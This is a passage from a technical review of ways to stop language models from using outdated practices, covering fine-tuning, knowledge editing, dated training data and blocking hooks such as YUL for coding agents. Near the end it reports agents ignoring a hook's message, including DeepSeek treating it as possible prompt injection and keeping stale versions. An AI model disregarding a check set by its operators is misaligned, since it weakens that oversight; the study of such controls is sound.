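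| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 14.2 | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7 | 11.8 | 7.7 | 10.2 |

Across all their runs, Öncel and colleagues fitted the line

lost = 0.60 × gained + 2.5 percentage points

The expected loss for a run that gains 20 points of correct answers is therefore 14.5 points, leaving a net gain of 5.5. A run that gains less than about six points will probably lose more than it gains. Some of the loss is probably due to guessing, since a guessed answer to a true-or-false question can switch from right to wrong by chance. On multiple-choice questions, where guessing matters less, OLMo 2 7B gained 11.8 points on newer events and lost 6.0.

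General abilities suffered little, with each model's average over 13 standard tests staying within one percentage point of its original score. The largest loss on a single test was six points, on a test of common sense, in the OLMo 2 family, which had also learned a great deal from the new text. Llama models, which had seen more text in their original training, generally learned less. The researchers suggest that heavily trained models have less room for new knowledge, but the families also differ in other ways.

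The findings are encouraging for anyone with a limited budget. Training on the best six billion tokens worked about as well as training on all 40 billion, and performance levelled off within the first third of training. LoRA matched full training when the added matrices were large enough, although it saved memory rather than time. The gains also lasted through the later fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. The reported gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best learning rate for each model after seeing the results. Repeating one run changed the result by 0.015, about a third of the average gain on newer events.

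News questions are also an easier case than changed practices. A model can learn who won an election in 2025 without losing any facts about 2021, but to adopt a new function it has to stop using the old one.

### Cost, reach and side effects

The methods suit quite different problems:

| Method | What it takes | What it can change | Measured side effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning to a year | 5,000 questions the model can partly answer | Short factual answers on many topics | Little loss of facts from other years |
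| Fine-tuning on worked examples | Two to ten examples per function | The functions in the examples | From none to more than half of general coding ability |
| Editing with AdaLoRA-L | One example and about four seconds per edit | One call | 6 to 14 more of every 100 unrelated calls change |
| Reinforcement learning on update notes | About 2,000 checked examples | Any change described in the prompt | About 2 to 4 points of general coding ability |
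| Continued pretraining | Billions of tokens and eight large processors | Anything the new text covers | About 0.6 right answers lost for each one gained, plus a small fixed loss |

Editing takes by far the fewest resources when a single function has been renamed, but it needs a specific target, which is missing when the outdated practice is a whole style of work. For example, programmers paste user input into database queries in countless ways, and no single function call identifies them all. Correcting that habit would take varied examples from many kinds of program, or newer text that mostly uses the safe version. Training on a whole body of guidance can also work, as it did when researchers trained Qwen3-4B on current US cancer guidelines.

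Four seconds per edit is only the computing time. Someone still has to write the register, find the examples and test the edited model. Where possible, a team should keep its changes in a separate LoRA file so that it can remove them without retraining if something unrelated breaks.

### Why the old habit survives

Training a model to write a new call doesn't necessarily stop it from writing the old one. Suppose that at some point in a program, a model gives `torch.lstsq` a probability of 60% and `torch.linalg.lstsq` 5%. After fine-tuning, the new name has 50% and the old one 40%. If the software always picks the most probable name, the model will pass a test on that program. But if the software samples from these probabilities, the old call will still appear 40% of the time, and a few lines of old code nearby may be enough to make it the most probable name again.

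*Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that the old answers stayed highly probable as ordinary fine-tuning taught the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 new facts. The old and new answers are often similar, so a change to the weights that makes one more probable can do the same for the other. This is likely to happen with the two PyTorch names, which share most of their text and appear in nearly identical programs.

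After fine-tuning with LoRA, the model gave the new answer about 97% of the time when the question matched its training, but old answers reappeared when questions were reworded. On reworded questions from one set of invented facts, it gave the new answer only 25.3% of the time and the old one 9.8%. In 17.1% of cases, further training on unrelated facts brought back old answers that had seemed to be gone.

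To measure the danger, Nguyen and colleagues define the margin

*m* = log *p*(new answer) − log *p*(old answer)

In the invented example, the margin after fine-tuning is log(0.5/0.4) = 0.22, so a small change can reverse the model's choice. If a later update changes the weights by Δ, the new answer is sure to stay ahead when

*m* > −∇*m* · Δ + (κ/2)‖Δ‖²

The first term on the right depends on whether the later update pushes against the new answer, which nobody can know in advance. The second term grows with the size of the update and with κ, which measures how sharply the margin's slope can change as the weights move. A developer can therefore make the correction safer by widening the margin or reducing κ.

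Their method, CoRSA, tries to do both. It trains the model to prefer the new answer when shown alongside the old one, and to tolerate small shifts in its weights. Old answers to the same reworded questions fell from 9.8% to 1.3%, and reactivation after further training fell from 17.1% to 7.7%. The benefit for code was smaller. On *CodeUpdateArena*, CoRSA succeeded on the first attempt 20.4% of the time, compared with 17.7% for LoRA.

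The results of Wang, Chu and colleagues also suggest that showing a model what to avoid helps. Three of their five training methods used pairs of old and new calls, with the old one marked as worse. One of these three methods did best at filling in updated arguments in four of the five models, and plain fine-tuning did best in the fifth.

An outdated practice may be hardest to remove when the model's training data contains no examples of avoiding it. In the editing study, corrections to DeepSeek-Coder carried over to new contexts slightly less well for functions deprecated after its training cutoff. The comparison included only six such functions, but researchers also found recently deprecated interfaces harder to unlearn.

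A test of any update should therefore count how often the model uses the old practice as well as the new one, both in reworded tasks and in projects full of old code, and the count should be repeated after each later update. Continued pretraining needs this check most, because new web crawls contain so much old text. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in the crawls that Öncel and colleagues used were not in an earlier crawl. They think the repeated pages helped the models keep their older knowledge, and the same pages would also preserve older habits.

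## Dating and replacing old training data

New web crawls still contain many old pages, so a developer who wants a more current model may have to change the training text itself. The developer can add a date to each document so that the model learns which practices are old. Leaving out documents from some years, or giving them less weight, changes how much old text the model trains on. If a corrected version of a document already exists, the developer can train on that instead.

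### Putting the year in front of the text

In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021), Dhingra, Cole and colleagues dated training text by putting the year in front of it. They further trained T5, an early Google language model, on news articles from 2010 to 2018. Most examples hid a name or a date in a sentence, and the model had to fill the gap. The right ending for "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" is Real Madrid after the prefix `year: 2012` and Juventus after `year: 2019`.

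One experiment compared a model trained on articles labeled with their years, a model trained on the same articles without the years, and nine models each trained on a single year's articles. The test questions covered facts that change, such as a politician's office or a player's team.

| Training | F1, facts from 2010–18 | F1, facts from 2019–20 | Perplexity, news from 2019–20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
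| No dates | 28.1 | 19.8 | 14.37 |
| One model per year | 28.5 | 21.8 | 23.30 |
| Year as a prefix | 29.6 | 22.2 | 13.58 |

The prefix helped only modestly, with no gain in the smallest model and about two points in the largest, which had 11 billion parameters. But it did correct some outdated answers, which are the relevant kind of error. For 2019, the undated model still named Janet Yellen as head of the US Federal Reserve, while the dated one named Jerome Powell, who had replaced her in 2018. No model could give facts that changed after its training text ended.

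In the earlier invented example, nine years of pages describe the old practice and one year describes the new one, so a model trained without dates gives the old practice a probability of 90%. A model trained with dates can in principle learn separate probabilities for each year and give the new practice 100% when the prompt includes the current year. The old pages stay in the data but don't lower that probability.

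Recent pages that repeat the old practice still affect the dated model. If they make up 40% of the pages from the tenth year, the model gives the new practice a probability of 60%, so the new practice is the most probable answer. If they make up more than half, the old practice will be the most probable answer in the dated model too.

Dates also reduced the training needed for later updates. Dhingra and colleagues trained the finished models further on an equal mix of articles from 2019 and earlier years. After 10,000 steps, the dated model matched one they had retrained for 300,000 steps. The undated model also learned the 2019 facts but got worse on facts from earlier years.

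### Which date to write

A publication date is only a rough guide to when a statement was true because, as Dhingra and colleagues point out, news articles also discuss past events and future plans. Only 3.9% of the sentences in their data included a year between 2010 and 2018, so the article's date was the best available estimate for nearly all the others.

The mismatch between a document's publication date and the period its content reflects is probably worse for practices. A tutorial from 2022 can still call `torch.lstsq`, which was deprecated by then, and a label based on publication date would present the call as a 2022 practice. A court judgment from 2025 may correctly apply the law as it stood in 2017. A register of changed norms could supply better labels, because it records when each practice began and ended. The tutorial's label could then give both the tutorial's date and the date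 of the deprecation.

Large web collections often have an even less useful date, the day a crawler collected the page. *TiMoE* (2025) trained a separate small model on each slice of time and excluded every model newer than the year in the question. This produced roughly 15% fewer answers that did not fit the year. But the slices follow collection dates, and labels made from those dates would mark old advice as current if the page was collected recently.

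### How a date in the prompt reaches the answer

A model also needs a date in the prompt to choose the matching version. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) traced how four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters process a year in prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They kept only cases in which the model answered correctly for at least two years that had different correct answers.

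To find where the year mattered, they stopped later words in the prompt from reading it, a few layers at a time. They also ran each prompt with two different years and copied parts of the internal activity from one run into the other. The year turned out to reach the answer by two routes:

- **Through the name.** In the early and middle layers, the model combines the year with the name. Copying the activity at "Ronaldo" from a 2010 prompt into a 2020 prompt made his 2010 club more likely and his 2020 club less likely, and hardly affected his other clubs.
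- **Directly.** From the middle layers onward, the last word of the prompt also draws on the year, and later layers turn this into a preference for one answer.

The two effects roughly add up to the effect with both routes open. Their sum came within 5% of it in three models and fell 7% short in the fourth. The route through the name accounted for 64% to 75% of the effect in questions about political offices, but only 20% to 46% in questions about sports teams.

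The most useful finding for stale norms is that the change at the name was mostly specific to that person. A general signal for the year, which the researchers estimated from other people's names, reproduced at most about a quarter of that change. A date in a prompt therefore seems to select among a model's dated facts about one subject, rather than move the whole model to another year. This fits the result from van Adrichem and colleagues, in which a year in the prompt changed the year in a model's output but hardly changed its verb tenses.

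Niwa and colleagues' result may also explain why models in *LibEvoBench* did not write better code when told the library version. If most code that calls a function carries no date or version number, the models had little chance to learn which call belongs to which release. This is speculative, because Niwa and colleagues tested only facts, not code, in English and with the year always at the start.

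### Choosing which years to train on

In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. Each model has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens, which took about 2,000 processor-hours. They built the models to test financial forecasting, where a model that has already read about a crash can appear to predict it.

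Later knowledge can also get in through fine-tuning, because present-day people or models usually write the example answers. The researchers therefore had a current model turn documents from each year into about 60,000 questions and answers. A program then discarded any pair containing a word that was in neither the source document nor a short list of connecting words.

To check the cutoffs, they measured each model's perplexity on company headlines from successive quarters. The 2020 model's perplexity began rising steadily around 2020, and the other models' perplexity did the same at their own cutoffs. When asked about Claude Code, a product from February 2025, the 2024 model invented an answer. These results show that the models know little about events after their cutoffs, but the checks could miss a few later pages in the training data, which would barely change average perplexity.

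An early cutoff seemed to reduce general ability only slightly. The 2013 model averaged 39.4 over seven standard tests and the 2024 model 41.8, while five open models of similar size scored between 36.6 and 41.1. However, much of the dated models' strength relative to the open models comes from one test of following instructions. Without it, the 2024 model averages about 43 and the best open model about 45. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question, every model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so models this small can't be used to measure how much academic knowledge a cutoff removes.

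This evidence about stale norms is indirect, because Yan and colleagues wanted to exclude later text, while removing an old norm means excluding earlier text. Filtering by collection date works for excluding later text, since a crawler can't collect a page before it is written, but it doesn't reliably exclude earlier text, because a page collected last week may be twenty years old.

The single-year models in the first table are closer to a test of dropping old text. The one trained further on 2018 articles alone scored higher on facts from 2019 and 2020 than the undated model (21.8 against 19.8), but it was much worse at predicting news from those years, with a perplexity of 23.30 against 14.37. Most of what a model learns from older articles is still useful. But *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that models lose more performance when trained on old text and tested on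 new text than the reverse. Together, these results favour giving recent text more weight rather than deleting the rest.

### Putting recent text in order

The order of the training text can also determine which version of a fact a model gives by default. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) trained small models on invented biographies of at least 25,000 people, with dated records from 2000 to 2024 showing changes in employer and other details. Models trained on each person's records in chronological order did well on the last period in training but forgot the others, while models trained on the same records in random order could answer for any year.

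The explanation depends on how much the year helps the model predict the next words:

benefit of the year = lowest average penalty without it − lowest average penalty with it

In the example with 9,000 old pages and 1,000 new ones, a model that ignores the year has an average loss of at least −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.33 per page, while a model that uses the year can reach zero. But if the pages come in date order, almost every stretch of training contains only one of the two practices. The year then adds almost no information, so the model does not learn to rely on it.

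Zhao and Zhu shuffled the older records and kept the recent ones in order. Only this arrangement produced high scores on both dated questions about the past and undated questions about the present. It also worked for invented software interfaces whose details changed between versions. A small model correctly answered 98% to 99% of questions about the latest version and kept its knowledge of the older ones.

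Most users don't put a date in their question, so a good default matters more to them than the ability to answer for any year. Ordered models were also cheaper to correct later. The researchers estimate the number of training steps for a correction as

steps ≈ gap between the old and new answers / speed at which training closes it

Models trained in date order sometimes had a larger gap, but they closed it about 2.5 times as fast on average. Models trained with only the recent records in order needed 16% to 44% fewer steps than those trained on fully shuffled records, and the corrections damaged fewer other facts.

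The invented data made the task easier than it would be with real web pages. Each record was correct for its year, so the newest text never repeated an outdated answer. In a real crawl, the last pages a model is trained on would include old advice too.

### Models trained only on text from before 1918

Models of historical text have the most extreme limits on the dates of their training data. For *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained models with up to 349 million parameters on about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. The models reproduce the period's prejudices as well as its spelling. When Kocur prompted a 107-million-parameter model with the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", it described a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office, a stock figure in hostile writing of the time.

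That prompt was leading, so Kocur also tried 2,577 neutral ones on the largest model. The model mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group in 320 of its continuations (12.42%). Kocur read 32 of these and judged three prejudiced. This suggests that about 1% of all continuations of neutral prompts are prejudiced, although with so few read, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 3%.

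The result shows how a model behaves when its training data contains the old norms but none of the later writing that rejected them. A model trained without the old text might still learn those norms, since modern books also quote, reprint and sometimes defend old prejudices.

Even a cutoff of 1918 was hard to enforce. Kocur found 13 scans from a lending collection of modern editions that had passed the date filter, and the catalogue's date field did not reveal any of them. Years within the text were no more reliable. Scanning errors had turned 1289 into 1989 in one encyclopedia, and a notice from 1908 mentioned 1968 as the year a loan would end. After all the checks, between 0.04% and 0.38% of the text was still known or suspected to be later than 1918. Kocur did not check for books from before 1800, so the collection may also include some of those.

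Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, had to remove library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from their 54 billion tokens of English. They describe another group's model with a 1930 cutoff that could name the US president of 1936. Their own model has 7.24 billion parameters and scored 43.3% on a set of easy science questions, compared with 77.4% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model. The cutoff is only part of the reason, since modern developers also have far more text and cleaner text, and the questions assume modern science.

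Excluding old text from training data would be even harder than excluding text written after a cutoff date. A book from 1913 can't quote one from 1950, so later text gets into a collection of old documents only through wrong dates and modern additions. But new documents often contain old text legitimately, in quotations, reprints and copied code.

### Replacing files that somebody has already fixed

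Programmers record their corrections, so a developer can look for the corrected version of a file instead of guessing from its age. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, did this for Stack v2, a public set of code for training models. The full set has about 583 million distinct files, and a smaller, more heavily filtered edition has 87 million. Their method has four steps:

1. Take the file's hash, which the version-control system Git calculates from the contents.
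2. Look up the hash in World of Code, a research archive of nearly all public software projects, with more than 26 billion versions of files.
3. Find every change, in any project, that started from exactly those contents. The file after the change is a newer version.
4. Search the programmer's note on the change for words such as "fix", "bug" and "patch", and for the catalogue number of a known vulnerability.

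| | Full set | Smaller edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files with a newer version | 17.30% | 10.18% |
| Share of those that a bug fix had changed | 17.31% | 14.36% |
| Original files that nobody ever changed | 58% | 53% |

By these estimates, about 3% of the full set, or 17 million files, had a bug that somebody had already fixed. In the smaller edition, 19,944 files had a later version that fixed a known vulnerability, covering 6,947 different vulnerabilities. Half of the updates dated from June 2020 or earlier, years before Stack v2 came out in 2024, so its builders could have used many of the newer versions.

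The share of bug fixes is less certain than the share of newer versions. When the researchers checked 20 supposed fixes by hand, three were not clearly fixes. They also estimated this share by sampling changes rather than files, which probably gives too much weight to files that many projects copied and changed.

If a hundred projects copied a file and only one repaired it, a developer can use the file's hash to trace all hundred copies to the repair. This works only if the copies are identical, because even one extra space changes the hash. A few lines pasted into a longer file can't be matched to the original by hash. The unsafe file server described earlier spread partly as pasted snippets, and few projects fixed it, so replacement would leave most copies of that flaw in the training data.

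It also can't help with files that nobody ever changed. Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect that few people use those files and suggest that developers favour code with some history of revision, but they have not tested whether such code is better.

A newer version of a file isn't necessarily current. A programmer may fix a spelling mistake but leave a deprecated call in place. Many files also have several successors, because different projects change the same file in different ways. In one sample, 788,059 files had 1,462,363 newer versions. A developer needs a rule for choosing among them, and has to repeat the search because the chosen version may also have a successor.

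Nobody in this study trained a model on the repaired files, so their effect on generated code is unknown. The 19,944 vulnerable files are about 0.02% of the smaller edition, so replacing them would probably have little effect on a model's general coding habits. The replacements could matter more when a model reproduces a particular project's code from memory, as strong coding agents sometimes did in the security tests, because the model would have memorised the repaired file instead of the vulnerable one.

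The same approach could work for other documents with a clear version history, such as statutes and Cochrane reviews. Textbooks and websites that repeat the old version would remain in the training data, as pasted snippets do.

### What a model loses without old text

Deleting old text would make a model less useful to people who still need the old practice, such as programmers who maintain old systems and lawyers whose cases fall under earlier law. Historians need the old norms, including offensive ones. Kocur argues that suppressing prejudiced output would spoil the historical models for research, and instead recommends a filter and clear labelling for any public version.

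A model also needs some knowledge of an outdated practice to recognise it. A model that had never seen `torch.lstsq` could hardly explain why an old program that calls it fails. A model that reviews code has to recognise a database query with user input pasted into it. Old calls can also help in fine-tuning as examples of what to avoid.

Deleting old text is most justified when it is dangerous and plentiful. Programmers don't need thousands of copies of an unsafe file server, and each unmarked copy makes the flaw look more normal. A developer could remove most of them and keep a few, each with a date, a note on what is wrong and the corrected code. Jahanshahi and Mockus's method already produces many of the necessary pairs of flawed and corrected code, which they suggest using to train models that repair code.

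When a practice was right in its time, dating the text and putting the recent part in date order seems to work better than deleting the old text, at least in experiments with invented data. To test this on real code, researchers could train copies of one model on the same files with dates, without dates, and with the old files replaced or removed. They could then count the deprecated calls each copy writes in new projects and check whether it can still maintain an old one.

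## Checking output automatically before it is used

Better documentation, retrained weights and cleaner training data make a model less likely to use an old practice, but none of them rules it out. A developer can also have a program check each piece of output, reject any that follows an outdated practice listed in the register of changed norms, and make the model try again.

A model may not follow a written guide, so *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) recommends a *hook* for any rule that must be followed. A hook is a command that the agent's software runs at a fixed point, such as just before the agent saves a file, and it can block the action. *Introducing Consort* (2026) argues that a measure counts as a control only if the agent cannot choose to ignore it.

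Some of a hook's benefit may come from its timing. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026), a coding agent's instructions already required it to test a fix before submitting it. A hook that repeated this instruction just before submission, without blocking anything, raised the agent's score from 62.5 to 72.5 on the tasks used to develop the hook.

### Repairing a call during generation

In a 2024 study, Wang and colleagues measured how often models call deprecated functions and tested two ways to repair those calls. Both start when a program finds a deprecated function in a completed line, such as `X, qr = torch.lstsq(B, A)`.

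- **ReplaceAPI** deletes the old name and everything after it, inserts `torch.linalg.lstsq`, and has the model write the rest of the line.
- **InsertPrompt** adds a comment to the code that names the deprecated function and its replacement, then has the model write the whole line again.

The researchers used cases in which the original programmer had called the new function but the model had called the old one. The table shows how often each repair produced the new function, and how often the line matched the programmer's, ignoring the names of returned values:

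| Model | ReplaceAPI: new function | ReplaceAPI: same line | InsertPrompt: new function | InsertPrompt: same line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeGen-350M | 92.1% | 30.8% | 25.7% | 8.9% |
| CodeGen-2B | 88.2% | 38.8% | 66.1% | 23.3% |
| CodeGen-6B | 85.2% | 43.5% | 77.4% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 99.6% | 31.7% | 93.5% | 24.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 90.9% | 42.2% | 85.3% | 29.1% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 99.5% | 48.1% | 95.5% | 43.3% |
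| GPT-3.5 | not possible | not possible | 97.2% | 20.5% |

ReplaceAPI has a high success rate largely because the program writes the new name itself. It fails when what the model writes next makes the call wrong. In one case, CodeGen-2B added `_meta_graph_def` to `tf.saved_model.load`, which turned it into the wrong function. InsertPrompt works only if the model follows the comment, and the smallest CodeGen model usually didn't. DeepSeek-Coder did better than even the largest CodeGen model, probably because its developers had trained it to follow instructions.

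Correcting the function name is only part of the repair. ReplaceAPI lets the model write new arguments, which is necessary when their order has changed, but it leaves all the code before the name unchanged. In the PyTorch example, the old function returned two values and the new one returns four, so a line that still begins `X, qr =` stops with an error.

ReplaceAPI also needs control over how the model generates each token, which the researchers didn't have for GPT-3.5, but rejecting the finished code and asking again works with any model. APILOT, a 2024 system from Bai and colleagues, parses the model's code and adds any outdated functions it finds to the next prompt as a ban list. Across seven models, this lowered the rate of deprecated functions from 28.78% to 5.71%. Parsing also avoids some false alarms. Bai and colleagues describe an older tool that searched for text patterns and flagged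 a harmless program because it printed a warning that MD5 is insecure.

### One rejected write

The same approach works on current agents. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes a hook that checks library versions. A project lists the libraries it needs in a file called a *manifest*, and a package manager downloads them from a public *registry*. Sharma and colleagues call a version stale if the manifest would not allow installation of the latest release.

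In their example, an agent working on a Python project needs some libraries:

1. The agent prepares a manifest that requires version 1.26.4 of NumPy, any version of pandas below 3, and a library called `numpyfast`.
2. YUL intercepts the file before the agent can save it and extracts the names and versions.
3. YUL looks up each name in PyPI, the Python registry. The latest releases are NumPy 2.5.4 and pandas 3.0.6, and `numpyfast` does not exist.
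4. YUL blocks the whole file. Its message gives the current NumPy version, suggests a pandas range from 3.0.6 up to but not including 4.0.0, and asks for a real package in place of `numpyfast`.
5. The agent corrects the manifest and tries to save it again, and YUL repeats the check.
6. When every line passes, YUL lets the agent save the file.

An invented package name is a security risk as well as a mistake, because an attacker can register it and publish malicious code under it. YUL also checks commands that install a particular version. It allows commands that don't specify a version, since the package manager will then fetch the latest one.

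### Versions typed from memory

Sharma and colleagues tested YUL on 60 tasks, ten for each of six package ecosystems. Each task asked for a feature without mentioning any library. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the OpenCode agent each did every task three times with the check and three times without. The researchers excluded runs in which the agent never declared the library the task was designed around.

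| Ecosystem | Opus: stale without YUL | DeepSeek: stale without YUL | Opus: corrected by YUL | DeepSeek: corrected by YUL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 29 | 27 of 29 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 5 of 6 | 22 of 22 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 | none needed | none needed |
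| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 | none needed | none needed |
| **All** | **42 of 146 (29%)** | **54 of 139 (39%)** | **39 of 42 (93%)** | **52 of 54 (96%)** |

GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on a project's code, raises the totals considerably. When it is excluded, the stale rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. A team's rate will therefore depend heavily on which ecosystems it uses.

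The agents typed most of the outdated versions from memory. GitHub Actions has no package manager command for looking up versions, and both agents wrote old ones, such as `actions/checkout@v4` when the latest was 7.0.1. For Python, JavaScript, Go and Rust, the agents usually ran a command that found the latest release. The outdated Rust versions came from runs in which they typed a number instead.

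In Maven, Opus queried the registry before writing the manifest in 24 of 30 runs. DeepSeek did so in 14, mostly to find the version of a single framework, and wrote the other versions from memory. DeepSeek chose stale versions about three times as often as Opus. The experiment did not control whether the agents looked versions up, so other differences between the models may contribute to the gap.

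Looking up the version didn't always help. DeepSeek twice used a Maven search service whose index was out of date. In another run, it found that the latest release of a MySQL library was 26.7.0, the first under a new numbering scheme, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability". A check that rejects old versions could have prevented that choice, though better information would not have.

YUL failed to correct five runs. In two Opus runs, the version was in a section of the Rust manifest that YUL didn't read. In a third, Opus kept an older version on purpose for compatibility. In the other two, DeepSeek treated YUL's message as unreliable. These failures show that YUL doesn't always prevent stale versions, although Sharma and colleagues present it as a guarantee against them.

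In 11 runs, DeepSeek's reasoning raised the possibility that YUL's message was a *prompt injection*, text that an attacker plants to take control of an agent. The versions YUL suggested were newer than DeepSeek's training data, and DeepSeek doubted one because it "doesn't sound real". In some runs it checked the suggestion and accepted it. Opus never raised this possibility, perhaps because Claude Code labels the message as coming from a hook and tells the model to treat hook messages as coming from the user. OpenCode returned the message as an ordinary tool error. The models also differ, so the label may not fully explain the difference, but a developer who writes a check should make its source clear to the agent.

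### Whether the newest version is the right one

Sharma and colleagues favour the latest release because it contains the newest security fixes. They cite a 2015 study by Cox and colleagues, in which systems with outdated libraries were four times as likely to have security issues. Neglected projects tend to have other problems too, so updating the libraries may not remove the whole difference. An older version isn't necessarily a stale norm, because its publisher may still support it.

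Some of the versions that the study counted as stale were deliberate choices. Both agents kept an older Go library because later releases needed a newer version of Go than the machine had. For a project that had to run on Java 7, they usually chose an old release of the Kotlin language, and DeepSeek found a suitable one by trying successively older releases. YUL's rules make no exception for such cases. Only one of the five failures involved a deliberate choice, so the check probably overrode most of the other deliberate choices. The study would have counted each override as a success because it scored the version numbers, not whether the finished programs worked.

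Forcing an upgrade on an existing project can be harder. *Update from Hell* (2026) describes DEPBENCH, a test of 203 tasks in which a library upgrade breaks a project. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, solved 104 of them. Limiting upgrades to minor releases doesn't fully solve the problem. Even minor releases and patches can break existing code, according to earlier findings cited in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026).

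The newest release can also be malicious. In September 2025, an attacker stole a maintainer's login and published harmful versions of chalk and other JavaScript packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reports that the harmful versions stayed online for about two hours. If the registry listed one of them as the latest release during that time, a check like YUL would have required it.

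Many projects now wait before adopting a new release. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites a review of ten attacks, eight of which lasted less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have avoided most of them. In *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026), GitHub announced a three-day wait for Dependabot, its tool that proposes library updates, except for security fixes. Before that change, 135 of the 1,462 popular projects that Tanaka and colleagues examined had set a wait, most often of seven days. They found no basis for calling either three or seven days optimal. Sharma and colleagues mention waiting periods only as something that keeps projects on old code longer.

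Waiting before installing a new release works only against attacks that somebody discovers quickly. It doesn't stop a backdoor that stays dormant for months or, as Datadog points out, accidental flaws in releases that have been public for longer than the wait. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that the method relies on other people installing the bad release first. That is partly true, but researchers and automatic scanners also examine new releases during the wait.

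Two automatic checks can also contradict each other. *dependency cooldown considered harmful* describes a project in which one check requires a release that fixes a security flaw while another hides that release until a waiting period ends. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, avoids this by lifting the waiting period when the installed version has a known flaw.

A better rule than "use the latest" would be to use the newest release that works with the rest of the project, has no known flaw and has been public for the full waiting period. A release that fixes a known flaw in the current version could skip the wait. Suppose version 4.1 of a library is a month old and 4.2 came out yesterday. The check would normally accept 4.1 and reject 4.2, but it would require 4.2 immediately if that release fixed a known flaw in 4.1.

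This rule would allow many versions that YUL rejects, but it would still catch real mistakes. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents chose a version with a publicly known flaw in 2.46% of the libraries they added or updated, compared with 1.64% for humans, who may have had different tasks. A fixed version was available in 87% of the agents' cases, but 37% of the agents' flawed choices needed a major upgrade to fix, compared with 13% of the humans'. Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* also found some libraries with no safe upgrade. Sonatype sells a service for choosing versions, but its finding is plausible, and a person has to decide what to do in those cases.

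### Which practices a program can check

A program can check a practice if the output shows which version of the practice the model followed and the current answer is in a form the program can read. Library versions and most deprecated functions meet both conditions. *Checkstyle+* (2025) cites a comparison in which conventional checking programs were generally more reliable than language models, though the models did better on rules that depended on context.

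Even a rule that takes one sentence to state can be hard to turn into a program. Android's checker warns developers not to start a secure random-number generator from a fixed value, because that makes its output predictable. To enforce this rule, the checker has to find every call named `setSeed`, confirm that it belongs to the secure generator, and work out whether the value is fixed.

Models can write some of these checks from a description. *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks* (Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on descriptions of 113 existing Android checks. With documentation and up to five attempts, the models produced checks that passed the original tests in 57% to 85% of cases. Of the checks that compiled but failed, 87% missed at least one problem they should have reported. This kind of error is easy to overlook because users see the same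 result as if the problem weren't there.

A program can often find an old practice but can't determine whether its use is a mistake. It could flag every citation of *Chevron* in a legal brief, but the brief might be explaining that the Supreme Court overruled it. A search for SHA-256 will match code that uses it to check a file, which is fine, and code that uses it to protect passwords, which isn't. In such cases the check should flag the output for review rather than reject it.

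Clinical advice is harder still to check, because the right treatment depends on the patient's other conditions, medicines and wishes, which may not appear in the output. A program can flag a drug that regulators have withdrawn, but advice that isn't flagged may still be unsafe. Calculations are easier to check. A hospital could recompute a model's estimate of kidney function with the 2021 equation and reject the estimate if the results differ, which would catch the old adjustment for race even when it doesn't appear in the output.

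### Keeping the checks current

An outdated check can spread an old practice to many projects. Tanaka and colleagues found 75 projects that had adopted a waiting period purely for security, 43 of them after a warning from an automatic checker. One such checker, zizmor, has a default minimum of seven days, which may be why seven days was the most common setting. If that advice became outdated, the warnings would keep projects following it.

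Each rule therefore needs a named owner, who should be someone able to judge the practice itself. That might be the developer who approves library upgrades, or a hospital pharmacist for a rule about drugs. The owner keeps the rule, its source and the date of the last review in the register. The following schedule would suit a software team, though nobody has tested how often these reviews need to happen:

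| When | Who | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every time the check runs | The program | Look up the current version in the registry, and record any failed lookup |
| Every week | The program | Run each rule on examples it should reject and examples it should accept |
| When an authority publishes a change | The rule's owner | Update the rule and its examples, then retest |
| When the model, agent software or check changes | The team that runs the agent | Repeat a set of ordinary tasks several times, with and without the check |
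| When an old practice gets past the check | The rule's owner | Add the case to the examples and correct the rule |
| Every three months | The rule's owner | Review the rule's source and all exceptions |

The weekly examples matter because a broken check can appear to work. Tanaka and colleagues found a project that had written `default: 4` instead of `default-days: 4`, so its waiting period had no effect. Tests can miss a broken check too. When Fakorede and colleagues replaced each Android check with one that did nothing, four of the 160 sets of tests still passed.

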